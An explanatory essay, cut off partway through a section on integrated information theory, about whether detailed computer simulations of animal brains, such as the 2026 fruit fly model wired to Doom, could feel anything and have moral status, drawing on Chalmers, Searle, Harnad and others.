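# Detailed brain simulations and the moral status of simulated animals

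## What a simulated animal brain is and why its moral status is disputed

A simulated animal brain is a computer model of an animal's nervous system. The program uses the state of every model nerve cell at one moment to compute their states at the next, and repeats this step to simulate activity over time. Neuroscientists build such models to test ideas about how brains produce behaviour. Some cover the roughly 300 nerve cells of a worm, others the whole mouse cortex, and a few steer a simulated body through a simulated environment. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulated animal could feel anything, and about what people would owe it if it could.

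The question became popular in September 2026. On 3 September, Google Research and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus released a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 nerve cells and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, *A connectomics milestone*, 2026). Anyone can download it. A simple model of a whole fly brain will run on consumer gaming hardware, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. By 6 September, a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, had connected such a model to the video game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory cells, and the program turns the resulting activity into game commands. When the player's character takes damage, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine cells of a kind that teaches living flies to avoid whatever came just before. Wormuth calls the pulse "reinforcement"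 (Gizmodo, *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*, 2026), while the Russian games site PlayGround.ru called it a "punishment" in *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*.

Some people online thought the pulse might cause harm. After coming across a Reddit user who spoke of torture, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault stated flatly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The Hungarian magazine Qubit agreed in *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), and reported that someone who pitied the flies had built them a virtual heaven of flowering meadows and fruit trees. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, admitted to "moral queasiness" although he thinks the fly model is unlikely to be sentient. He is uneasy partly because the data come from a living animal, and partly because of what the work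 may lead to. He suggests that people who treat a fly this way may treat a simulated cat or a human baby no better.

None of these writers believes that the Doom fly suffers, and they are probably right. But their conclusion combines claims about flies, about one rather crude model and about computers, and a better model could make part of it false.

### Neurons, synapses and wiring diagrams

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells through branching fibres and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. In many neurons, the incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and when the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. The neuron then recovers and can fire again. The rate and timing of spikes carry much of the information that passes through a brain.

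A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. At a chemical synapse, an arriving spike releases a substance that makes the next neuron either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Two neurons can share one synapse or many. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, which neuroscientists regard as a main basis of learning.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once and for much longer than a spike lasts. They play a large part in hunger, arousal and reward. Wormuth's pulse imitates one such effect by changing the strength of nearly 4,200 connections onto a single cell in the part of the fly brain that stores learned associations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main recent survey of the field, puts the number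 of known neuromodulatory signals in the hundreds and notes that most brain models still leave neuromodulation out.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. To make one, researchers stain a dead brain with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace every fibre from slice to slice. People then spend years correcting the tracing. The result can be written as a very large table A, in which entry A<sub>ij</sub> gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition.

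Mineault notes that such a table omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. A modeller has to guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them to data. Neuroscientists have long argued over how much the wiring alone can reveal about what a brain does. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes that debate as still open, even though recent models built from fly connectomes provide tentative evidence that structure reveals something about function.

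The number of neurons ranges from about 300 in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to about 100,000 in a zebrafish larva, 140,000 in a fruit fly's brain, 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. (The fruit fly figure comes from a map of a female brain that researchers published in 2024, as Live Science explains in *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The larger figure for the male fly includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord.) A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Complete connectomes exist only for animals at the small end of this range. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece in the 2025 survey was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons.

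### Simulation and emulation

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction. In their usage, a simulation is a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

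Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

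This use of "simulation" is narrower than the ordinary one. From here on, the word has its wider sense and covers any computer model of a nervous system that runs forward in time. An emulation is then a simulation that reproduces the nervous system's outputs by reproducing the processes that cause them.

The phrase "at a chosen level" leaves room for a lot of argument, since an emulation at the level of spikes may leave out everything that happens inside the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". As *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their survey, lays it out, a model has to:

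- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which are model neurons with no shape that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold;
- operate on the timescale of spikes.

To count as "whole brain" in the survey, a model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain (95% in the web summary). A model that meets this threshold can still predict the real animal poorly, because accuracy is a separate, quantitative matter. The survey does not address consciousness or ethics.

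That minimum is low for moral purposes. The "punishment" in the Doom program works through neuromodulators and learning, and the summary's list includes neither. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation of a fly without containing anything that corresponds to the fly's chemistry of reward and aversion. Schons, who co-wrote the survey, argues in his own essay that a viable emulation would also need modulatory systems such as hormones, certain cells other than neurons, and wiring that changes with activity. By his account, no existing model has all of these.

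The Doom fly is further off still. Its wiring comes from an animal, but the developer of each such project invents how game images enter the network and how its activity becomes movement, as Qubit points out. Real flies do not play the game, so there is no animal behaviour for the model to match.

### Sentience and moral status

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, such as pleasure and pain. The word is also used more loosely. Chalmers's *Sentience and Moral Status* distinguishes three uses: consciousness of any kind, feeling in particular, and mere responsiveness to stimuli. A smoke alarm and a simulated fly that reacts to an attack in a game are both sentient in the last sense, so the fly's reaction doesn't settle whether the attack hurts it.

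A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. On the standard view that Chalmers describes, humans have full moral status, dogs have at least some and cups have none. Things without moral status can still matter morally because of how they affect beings that have it. Much of Webb's unease seems indirect in this way, since it concerns the habits people form and the software that may come later. That unease could be entirely justified even if the fly model has no moral status.

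Mistakes about sentience have caused harm before. Surgeons commonly operated on newborns without anaesthesia until the 1980s, partly because they assumed that newborns feel no meaningful pain, as Weir recounts in *What It's Like To Be A Worm*. Practice changed in 1987, after physiological evidence accumulated and mothers campaigned. A mistake about a simulated animal could spread much faster, because any number of people can run the same free file at once.

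Philosophers generally agree that a being that can suffer has moral status, but they disagree about whether a being that cannot suffer may have it too. Chalmers thinks consciousness can be enough, even without the capacity for pleasure or suffering. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive, think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure, pain or any other good or bad experience, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to shorten a drive by an hour. He also considers people with a very narrow emotional range. If their lives count in full, he argues, it is hard to see how narrowing that range from tiny to zero could make a life unimportant.

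The philosopher Declan Smithies replies with the example of a blob on the ocean floor whose only experience is of occasional brightness. The blob is conscious, but Smithies concludes that it has no moral status because nothing could make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is unsure about the blob. He is also open to the idea that intelligence, rationality or agency might give a being some moral status without consciousness, and he notes that many environmental thinkers hold a similar view about trees.

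This dispute makes little practical difference for living animals. Chalmers treats it as controversial whether insects are conscious, but finds it very plausible that if they are, they feel pain. A simulation, however, might be conscious without feeling pain. For example, if a model that copied a fly's visual circuits but omitted its neuromodulators were conscious at all (a large assumption), it might be more like a Vulcan, a conscious being that feels no pleasure or pain, than like a fly.

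### The argument for simulated animals

The case for giving moral status to a simulated animal comes down to this:

1. The animal is sentient.
2. The model reproduces whatever makes the animal sentient.
3. A computer that runs the model can realise that thing, and does not merely describe it.

So the simulated animal is sentient, and has moral status.

The last step, from sentience to moral status, is the least contested. Chalmers, who is tentative about much else, asserts it without hedging. Each numbered premise needs a different kind of support. Experiments on living animals bear on whether flies or mice feel. Whether a model captures what matters depends on how its makers built it and how well it predicts the animal. The claim about computers is mostly philosophical, and no proposed measurement would settle it. If any premise fails, the argument gives no reason to think that the simulated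 animal feels. The simulated animal might still have moral status, since sentience may not be the only ground for it.

Behaviour is relevant to the argument through premise 2. When a simulated fly walks, feeds and grooms like a real one, this is some evidence that the model contains the causes of the real fly's behaviour. It is only some evidence because, as the diary example shows, a model can match a limited set of outputs and still have the wrong internal mechanisms.

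Functionalists hold that mental states depend on causal organisation, not on the material that realises it. They accept premise 3 because a computer can have the same causal organisation as a brain. They leave premise 1 to the study of animals. When they object to a particular model, they dispute premise 2 and how detailed the model has to be. A functionalist can deny that the Doom fly feels anything and still expect a sufficiently faithful emulation of a mouse to feel what a mouse feels.

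Biological naturalists deny premise 3 because they think consciousness depends on properties of living systems that a computer program does not reproduce. They can agree that flies and mice are sentient, and even that a model correctly represents every relevant process in the animal, and still deny that the model is conscious, because they think representing a process is not the same as having it. In their view, adding detail to the model or making it behave more like the animal would not make it conscious.

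Advocates of precaution leave all three premises open and ask what people should do in the meantime. They need to show only that sentience is a real possibility. The chance that the argument is sound is the chance of premise 1, times the chance of premise 2 given premise 1, times the chance of premise 3 given both. For illustration, chances of 30%, 10% and 50% would give 1.5%. Whether such a probability justifies restraint depends on how many simulated animals there are and what people would give up by holding back. Chalmers reasons similarly about beings that behave like humans but lack consciousness. He argues that if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as conscious chickens, it would be reasonable to save a thousand of them over one chicken.

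## The view that a faithful emulation would feel what the animal feels

Functionalism is the main support for premise 3, the claim that a computer running a brain model can realise whatever makes an animal sentient. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On a simple version of the view, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that makes an animal pull back, guard the wound and later avoid the place where it was hurt. Activity in nerve cells can play that role, and so could anything else with the right causes and effects. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, an idea that *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) traces to Hilary Putnam's work of 1967.

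A sceptic can accept this as an account of what pain does and still ask whether a machine that did the same would feel anything. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) addresses this question by defending the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system that shares a conscious system's functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a headache.)

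A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules that determine each component's next state and the system's outputs from the current states of all the components and any outside inputs. It leaves out what the components are made of. To share an experience, two systems with the same organisation must also be in corresponding states at the time, since a sleeping twin does not share his brother's waking experience.

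Chalmers claims that in the actual world, as a matter of natural law, the right organisation always brings experience with it. He does not claim that experience is nothing more than organisation, but his weaker claim is enough for premise 3, provided that a computer can have the right organisation.

Many people find the principle hard to believe. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could, with suitable instructions, act out the organisation of a brain, and he thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. John Searle made the same objection using a system of water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons to produce a mind, and yet they do. Because intuition doesn't settle the question, he tries to settle it with an argument about replacing a brain piece by piece.

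### The gradual replacement argument

Chalmers supposes that a silicon copy of someone's brain, which he calls Robot, has the same functional organisation as the original but feels nothing. He then imagines a series of cases between the person and Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and communicate digitally, so they need no converters between them. As chips replace more neurons, the silicon region has biochemistry only at its edges, and in the last case it has none. Every system in the series behaves just as the person would.

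The person has rich experience and Robot has none, so experience must disappear somewhere between the two. It could vanish all at once, but then swapping a single neuron back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has a jump of that kind.

Experience could instead fade. Chalmers describes Joe, halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. The players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but Joe sees only tepid pink and murky brown. Where the original person has a throbbing headache, Joe has a faint twinge. Since Joe has the same functional organisation as the person, he still exclaims about the vivid colours and complains about his head. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the alternative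 that nothing fades and Robot is conscious.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper on the opposing side, restates the argument as an induction in which one swap makes a negligible difference, so consciousness stays the same after any number of swaps. In that form the argument is weak, because the same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap. Chalmers anticipated the comparison. He allows that experience might come in degrees, and he rejects the halfway cases for a separate reason, which is that Joe would be enormously wrong about his own experience and unable to detect the error.

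Searle suggested that Joe might not be mistaken. As chips replace more of his neurons, Joe might realise with horror that he is going blind, while his voice keeps reporting a red object in front of him. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could support this horror. Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would be unlikely to accept that the chips support the new thoughts.

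A second version of the argument makes the change sudden and reversible. If a person and a silicon copy had different experiences, then somewhere in the series there would be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, say of red and of blue. Chalmers installs the silicon version of that tenth in the person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change the person's experience between red and blue. But because the person's organisation stays the same, they would never notice the change, even while paying full attention. Chalmers calls these "dancing qualia" and finds them harder to accept than the case of Joe. The same argument applies if the switch turns a feeling on and off.

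Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument and says that an opponent can still accept that someone like Joe could be badly wrong about his own experience. Accepting this may be easier than he thinks. Someone who doubts that Robot is conscious already distrusts Robot's reports about its experience, and Joe's reports come from the same organisation. People with ordinary brains are normally right about their own experience, but this may not extend to someone with chips in half of his head. Chalmers says that when people really are this wrong, as patients who deny their own blindness are, their reasoning is impaired, and Joe's is not. That is a fair reply, but it also relies only on cases of people without chips in their heads.

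Even so, anyone who thinks that silicon would extinguish experience has to say what happens to experience partway through the replacement, and every answer is hard to accept. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists gradual replacement among the reasons to think that digital minds are possible, and lists among the reasons for doubt that experience may need a biological substrate.

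### Replacing a mouse's neurons

The same argument applies to a mouse with a burnt paw, assuming that mice feel pain. If chips replaced its 70 million neurons one at a time, each doing what its neuron did, the mouse would go on licking the paw and keeping its weight off it. If the all-silicon mouse felt nothing, the pain would again have to stop at a single swap or fade over many.

The argument against a sudden loss of experience doesn't depend on what the subject says, so it applies equally to animals. The argument against fading is harder to apply to them, because Joe was implausible only in being mistaken about his own experience. A mouse makes no claims about its pain and may have no beliefs about it either, so a half-silicon mouse whose pain had faded might not be wrong about anything. Chalmers relies on the fact that conscious beings "with the appropriate conceptual sophistication"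 can form reasonable judgments about their experiences, and few people would credit a mouse with that sophistication, let alone a fly.

Chalmers points out that in familiar cases, poorer experience comes with poorer function, which might also support this view. Dogs, for example, have a less rich experience of colour than people, and they also tell fewer colours apart. A mouse whose pain faded while its brain and behaviour carried on as before would break that pattern. But people judge a dog's colour experience by which colours it can tell apart, so the example can hardly show that experience never varies independently of function.

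The switch argument works better for a mouse than the slow-fade argument does. Chalmers observes that his subject does not startle or become distracted when the experience flips, and a mouse is capable of both reactions. If flipping the switch made severe pain vanish and return without shifting the mouse's attention, the pain would have strangely little effect. This argument needs a link between feeling and attention, a weaker requirement than beliefs about feelings. It still assumes that the feeling itself draws the mouse's attention, and an opponent could say that the brain process does that whether or not the mouse feels anything.

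The best argument that an emulated mouse would feel what a mouse feels probably starts with humans. Chalmers states his principle for any conscious system, and if chips preserve human pain, it would be odd for the same kind of chip to abolish a mouse's. An opponent would need a law of nature under which material matters only in animals that cannot reflect on their experience. Chalmers considers a similar view, that experience at the unattended edge of a person's vision might depend on material although experience at the centre does not, and calls it theoretically unsatisfying in the extreme. But he cannot refute it with the switch, because nobody would expect a person to notice a change they were not attending to. If a mouse never attends to its own experiences as such, the switch might not show anything about its experience at all.

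The argument gives some reason to believe that a silicon mouse would feel what a mouse feels, but most of its support comes from the human case. A reader who finds it only mildly persuasive for humans should find it less persuasive for mice.

### What a replacement part has to do

All of this assumes that the chips do everything the neurons they replaced did for the rest of the brain, including their part in neuromodulation and learning. Chalmers leaves out glia, the brain's other main type of cell, but says that if they play a role in the brain's organisation, they count as components and need replacing too.

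The argument therefore requires a detailed model. A chip that did only what a point neuron does could not replace a dopamine cell in a living fly, because the cell's neighbours would stop receiving dopamine. The fly would then learn differently, its organisation would have changed, and Chalmers's principle would no longer apply. A rough test for premise 2 is whether the model's version of each part could, with suitable converters, replace the living part without changing how the rest of the brain behaves. Nobody can run this test on a whole brain, but it shows why matching the wiring alone is not enough.

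Chalmers argues that the description of a system must be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser level might be, though some functionalists look for the relevant organisation inside the living cell. A mouse's dispositions include how it would respond to situations no experimenter has tried and what it would learn from them, so a model that matches mice on a handful of tasks falls far short of this standard.

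Pelczar requires much less in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He argues that a system can have a conscious mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to that of a human brain, whatever its internal structure. He concludes that conscious machines are closer than most people realise. On his view, a simulated mouse could use mechanisms quite unlike a mouse's and still be conscious. Chalmers's argument would not support that conclusion, because it depends on preserving the mechanism at every step.

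It is also possible that no chip could reproduce the brain's organisation. Chalmers says that this would not affect his principle, which concerns only systems that do share the organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is therefore compatible with laws of nature that let only neurons, glia and the like realise the organisation that consciousness requires. In that case Chalmers would be right about experience, but his principle would not apply to any simulated mouse.

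### From a brain of chips to a program

The series of replacements ends with millions of chips, connected like the neurons they replaced and all working at once. An ordinary computer running a mouse simulation instead stores the state of each model neuron as numbers in memory, which its processors fetch, update and write back. A person could accept that the mouse with a silicon brain has feelings and still doubt that the program feels anything.

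Chalmers continues the series by imagining a tiny person in place of each neuron, following the same rules. These people then take over one another's tasks and keep written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work and the rest of the "brain" consists of marks on paper. He argues that if each change preserves the causal organisation, it also preserves the experience. The experience would belong to the whole system, not to the person running it. A processor working through a memory is in much the same position as that person.

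Whether the organisation really survives depends on what it means for a physical thing to run a program. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, gives a definition. Describe the computation by a list of component states, S<sup>1</sup>, S<sup>2</sup>, S<sup>3</sup> and so on, with a rule for each component:

S<sup>i</sup>(next) = F<sub>i</sub>(S<sup>1</sup>, S<sup>2</sup>, …, S<sup>n</sup>; inputs)

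A physical system implements the computation if each component can be matched to a separate part of the system, normally a distinct physical region, so that the parts' states and the inputs at one step reliably cause the states that the rules give for the next. This must hold for every possible combination of states, including those that never occur. With 1,000 components that can each take ten values, there are at least 10<sup>1000</sup> conditions to meet. Searle had claimed that his wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation. On this definition it almost certainly does not, because nothing in the wall guarantees the right transitions.

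Chalmers concludes that a computation is an abstract specification of causal organisation. If a program specifies the organisation of a mouse's brain, a computer that implements the program has that organisation and so, by the principle of organisational invariance, has the same kind of experiences as the mouse. He agrees that most properties do not carry over in this way. If the parts of a stomach were replaced with metal ones that preserved the pattern of causes, digestion would eventually stop, because it needs particular chemistry. He bases his view that experience is an exception on the replacement argument.

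Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues against treating minds as an exception to the rule that simulating something doesn't reproduce it. However exact the model, a simulated furnace doesn't heat a house, and nothing moves in a simulated solar system. The computer has the causal structure of hardware executing an algorithm, which mirrors the planets only in the sense that people can interpret its symbols as standing for them. Harnad thinks people make an exception for minds because only the one who feels can observe the feeling, so nobody can check that it is missing from a simulated brain the way they can check that a simulated heart pumps no blood.

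Harnad makes the same complaint about the switch. If feeling is a physical property like heat, it could come and go with each flip, and the subject could do nothing to reveal the change, because Chalmers has stipulated that inputs and outputs stay the same. As Harnad puts it, "you get out of a premise what you put into it." He allows that a synthetic device might feel, just as a synthetic heart pumps blood, but he argues that feeling may depend on some physical dynamics that symbol manipulation lacks. He also doubts that a brain divides neatly into sensors, muscles and a purely computational core. Even an embodied simulation has only a simulated body, so it lacks the real sensors that he would require of a robot.

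Harnad's examples do not show that feeling is like heat. Chalmers already grants that heat, flight and digestion do not carry over to a simulation, so the examples only restate the question of whether feeling does. But Harnad does show that the sceptic has to accept a subject who loses a feeling and cannot act on the loss or, if Chalmers is right about beliefs, even think about it. That is hard to accept for a human but easier for a mouse, which would never have reported the loss anyway. Extending the argument to animals therefore strains it at the same point as extending it to programs.

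A smaller complication is that large brain simulations often run many times slower than the brain, and a slow circuit cannot be switched back and forth with living tissue. Chalmers replies that one can run the experiment on a speeded-up version. That leaves open only the possibility that a change of speed alone alters experience, which he sees little reason to believe. If he is right, a simulated mouse would still experience a second of pain as a second, even if the computer took several minutes to produce it.

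### Collins on emulating insects

Collins (2019), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, applies this way of thinking to small animals. He expects insect brain emulation to be feasible within 20 years and proposes it as a step towards emulating the human brain. He says point neurons are almost certainly too simple, and wants each neuron divided into many compartments with their own electrical behaviour. He also wants the emulation to include synapses that change with use, chemical signalling, the influence of glia, hormones and a simulated body.

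To estimate the computing power, he first multiplies a fruit fly's 135,000 neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second, which gives about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second. The same method gives 10<sup>10</sup> for a honeybee. Since this ignores what happens inside each neuron, he then multiplies by 1.2 million, the operations per second required to model one neuron in detail. The results are 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the fly and 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the bee, both within reach of the fastest supercomputers of the time.

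The second step is doubtful because it multiplies the computation needed to run a neuron for a full second by the number of synaptic events, about 10,000 per neuron per second. Multiplying the computation per neuron by the number of neurons instead gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s for the fly, several thousand times less than Collins's total. Dividing each neuron into hundreds or thousands of compartments would raise the figure again, so his total may not be far off, but his calculation does not establish it. Either way, a lack of computing power is unlikely to be what prevents a detailed fly emulation.

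Collins then says that if a biologically accurate emulation reproduced an insect's behaviour, it "may very well exhibit some form of consciousness." A model that only behaved like a fly would not qualify, because he also requires biological accuracy. For support he cites integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness. This is an awkward choice, because the theory's leading proponents deny that an emulation on a conventional computer would be conscious. Collins does not argue that insects themselves are conscious, and he mentions honeybees that count and remember for months to show that insect brains are worth studying. His ethical worry is mainly about people. He wants insect emulations to prompt guidelines before anyone emulates a human and dismisses the result as a mere program. He admits that substrate independence, the idea that the same processing brings the same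 experience in any material, may be false.

### Emulation as a fixed point

A shorter argument has come up in recent debates about whether language models could matter morally. It treats the emulated human brain as a fixed point, a case that is supposed to be clear enough to settle others:

1. An emulated human brain would have moral status. Tormenting it would be wrong for the same reasons as tormenting a person.
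2. An emulated brain is not biological.
3. So moral status does not require biology, and whatever grounds it must be computational.

People who use the argument then look for the relevant computational features in other machines. Step 1 already assumes functionalism, as at least some of them say openly. A biological naturalist thinks the emulation feels nothing, so they would reject step 1, or at least need some ground other than feeling to accept it. The argument therefore adds no independent support to premise 3. Its use is to show that anyone who is sure a faithful emulation of their mother would matter cannot consistently dismiss every other machine on the ground that it isn't alive.

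The third step is also hasty. Even if biology is unnecessary, some other physical property might be necessary, as Harnad's view allows. Brains and certain machines could share this property, but running a program would not guarantee it.

Bradley and Saad (2025) begin from the same starting point in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* but are more careful. They imagine a company in 2080 that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and now creates Emma, an emulation based on the brain scans of thousands of people. They stipulate that by then the science of consciousness strongly suggests that a perfect emulation would share the experiences of its biological counterpart. Given that, they find it highly likely that Emma has welfare, and most of their paper is about how the company might wrong her. They also need only a weaker version of step 1, because in their sense a system merits moral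 consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. A person can accept that there is such a chance without being a functionalist.

Step 1 is less convincing for animals, because much of its appeal comes from imagining someone like Emma, who can argue and object. An emulated mouse can only behave like a mouse, and people disagree about whether even a real fly feels anything.

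### What the view implies for animals

If functionalism is true, an emulated animal has whatever moral status the original has because of its experiences. If mice feel pain, so do faithful emulations of mice, and their pain matters just as much. If flies feel nothing, a perfect emulation of a fly feels nothing either. Chalmers tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. By that standard, an emulated mouse would have the same status as a living one.

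An emulated mouse could have the same moral status as a living mouse but different welfare. Chalmers's principle compares systems in corresponding states with the same inputs, so it implies that an emulated mouse feels what a living mouse would feel in the same situation. That situation may be one that no living mouse has ever been in. For example, an emulation without a simulated body might feel what a mouse would feel if it lost all contact with its body. A functionalist who cares about mice therefore has reason to care about the details of an emulation's situation.

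Emulations that nearly work are harder to judge. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma starts out as an incoherent average of many brains, and her makers adjust her by trial and error over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity before she thinks clearly. At first it is uncertain whether she is conscious, and later she seems to be in something like a dream or a psychosis. The makers of a mouse emulation would probably go through many failed versions too. Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience does not cover these versions, because their organisation differs from a mouse's. They might have no experience, or an experience unlike anything a mouse has. Bradley and Saad warn that Emma could suffer harms that humans cannot imagine.

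A crude model, such as a network of point neurons, does not have a fly's functional organisation, even if people call it a fly or a "minimal brain emulation". A functionalist therefore has no more reason to attribute a fly's feelings to it than to any other program of similar complexity. They cannot rule out that it feels something, since a coarser organisation might be enough for some kind of experience. But to argue that it does, they would need a theory of which features of a fly's organisation matter for feeling, and evidence that the model has them.

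## The view that a computer simulation would feel nothing

A functionalist doubts that the Doom fly feels anything because the model is crude, and would reconsider if someone built a good one. Other philosophers and scientists think a program would feel nothing however closely it matched the animal. They deny premise 3, the claim that a computer running a brain model can realise whatever makes an animal sentient. They have different reasons for denying it and would rule out different machines.

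### Searle and the simulated storm

John Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook and copying out the replies. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of them. A computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system and that the room as a whole might understand. Chalmers gives the same reply for his example of a brain run by one person.

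A mouse can feel pain from a burnt paw without understanding anything, so Searle's comparison with a storm is more relevant here than his argument about understanding. A weather model can calculate a storm's wind, pressure and rainfall in great detail without making anything in the computer wet. Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulated pain to hurt. Harnad makes the same point with a simulated furnace, which produces no heat.

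If the argument works, it applies at every level of detail. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that a weather simulation consists of voltage patterns in silicon that people interpret as being about a storm, and that a finer simulation still consists of voltage patterns. By the same reasoning, a mouse model that tracked every ion channel would feel nothing, just like a network of point neurons. But the argument does not limit consciousness to living things. Searle allowed that a machine made of something else could be conscious if it had the brain's relevant causal powers, rather than a description of them.

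The best reply is that simulating some things reproduces them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies, and that people can play games on an emulated Atari. Sceptics can accept this. The neuroscientist Anil Seth says in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that simulating something is guaranteed to produce it only if computation is enough to produce it, as it is for calculation but not for rain.

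The dispute is about whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Rain has to consist of water, whereas anything that gets the relation between the numbers right is adding. If pain is whatever plays a certain causal role, as functionalists think, it is like addition. But people recognise their own pain by how it feels, and it isn't obvious whether that makes pain more like rain or addition. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who is sympathetic to the calculator reply, admits to never having seen a compelling argument that consciousness is computational. Chalmers's gradual replacement argument is probably the best argument that it is, but it is weaker for mice than for people.

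Some philosophers answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person caught in it. Seth objects that this assumes simulated people feel things. He is right, but the storm comparison also assumes that feeling is like wetness in that simulating it does not produce it.

Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that whether a machine counts as a model of a mouse depends partly on how people interpret its states, but its causal organisation does not, provided that those states are real divisions in the machine that affect what it does when someone interferes with it. They show that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation as a mouse has the same experiences, even if people also call it a simulation.

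They admit that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it is still useful for sorting cases. The downloadable fly connectome has no experiences on this account, because a file on a disk doesn't run. A table that listed the right output for every possible history of inputs would have none either, because nothing inside it would work like the animal's nervous system, though a running simulation might meet the account's conditions.

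Kanai and Ma conclude that a sceptic must identify which part of the relevant organisation the simulation lacks. That seems a little one-sided, because a functionalist also needs a reason to think that organisation is all that matters. But the storm comparison, like Harnad's furnace, doesn't settle whether a simulation would have feelings. To show that a simulated mouse feels nothing, a sceptic needs to explain what a real mouse has that the program lacks.

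### Integrated information theory

One such account is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. On this theory, the simulation would feel nothing because of the computer's physical structure, and adding more code to the program would not change that.

IIT starts from features that its proponents take every experience to have. One is unity. A person who sees a red ball has a single experience of a red ball, not one experience of red and another of a ball. The physical basis of an experience must therefore be unified too, which means that its elements must affect one another in a way that does not reduce to what the parts do separately. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much of this causal power a system loses when it is divided. Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that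 the theory attributes consciousness to systems that are a maximum of Φ, and identifies the character of an experience with the system's full structure of causes and effects.

A network with two on/off units, X and Y, illustrates the idea, though Kanai and Ma use it for a different purpose. At each step, X takes Y's previous value, and Y takes X's previous value unless an outside input reverses it. With the input off, the units swap values, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1).

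Anyone who knows the current values of X and Y can predict both values at the next step, which is two bits of information. If we cut the connections and feed each unit random values in place of its neighbour's, X's current value doesn't help predict its next one, and the same is true of Y. Separately, the units provide zero bits about their next values, so both bits belong to the whole.

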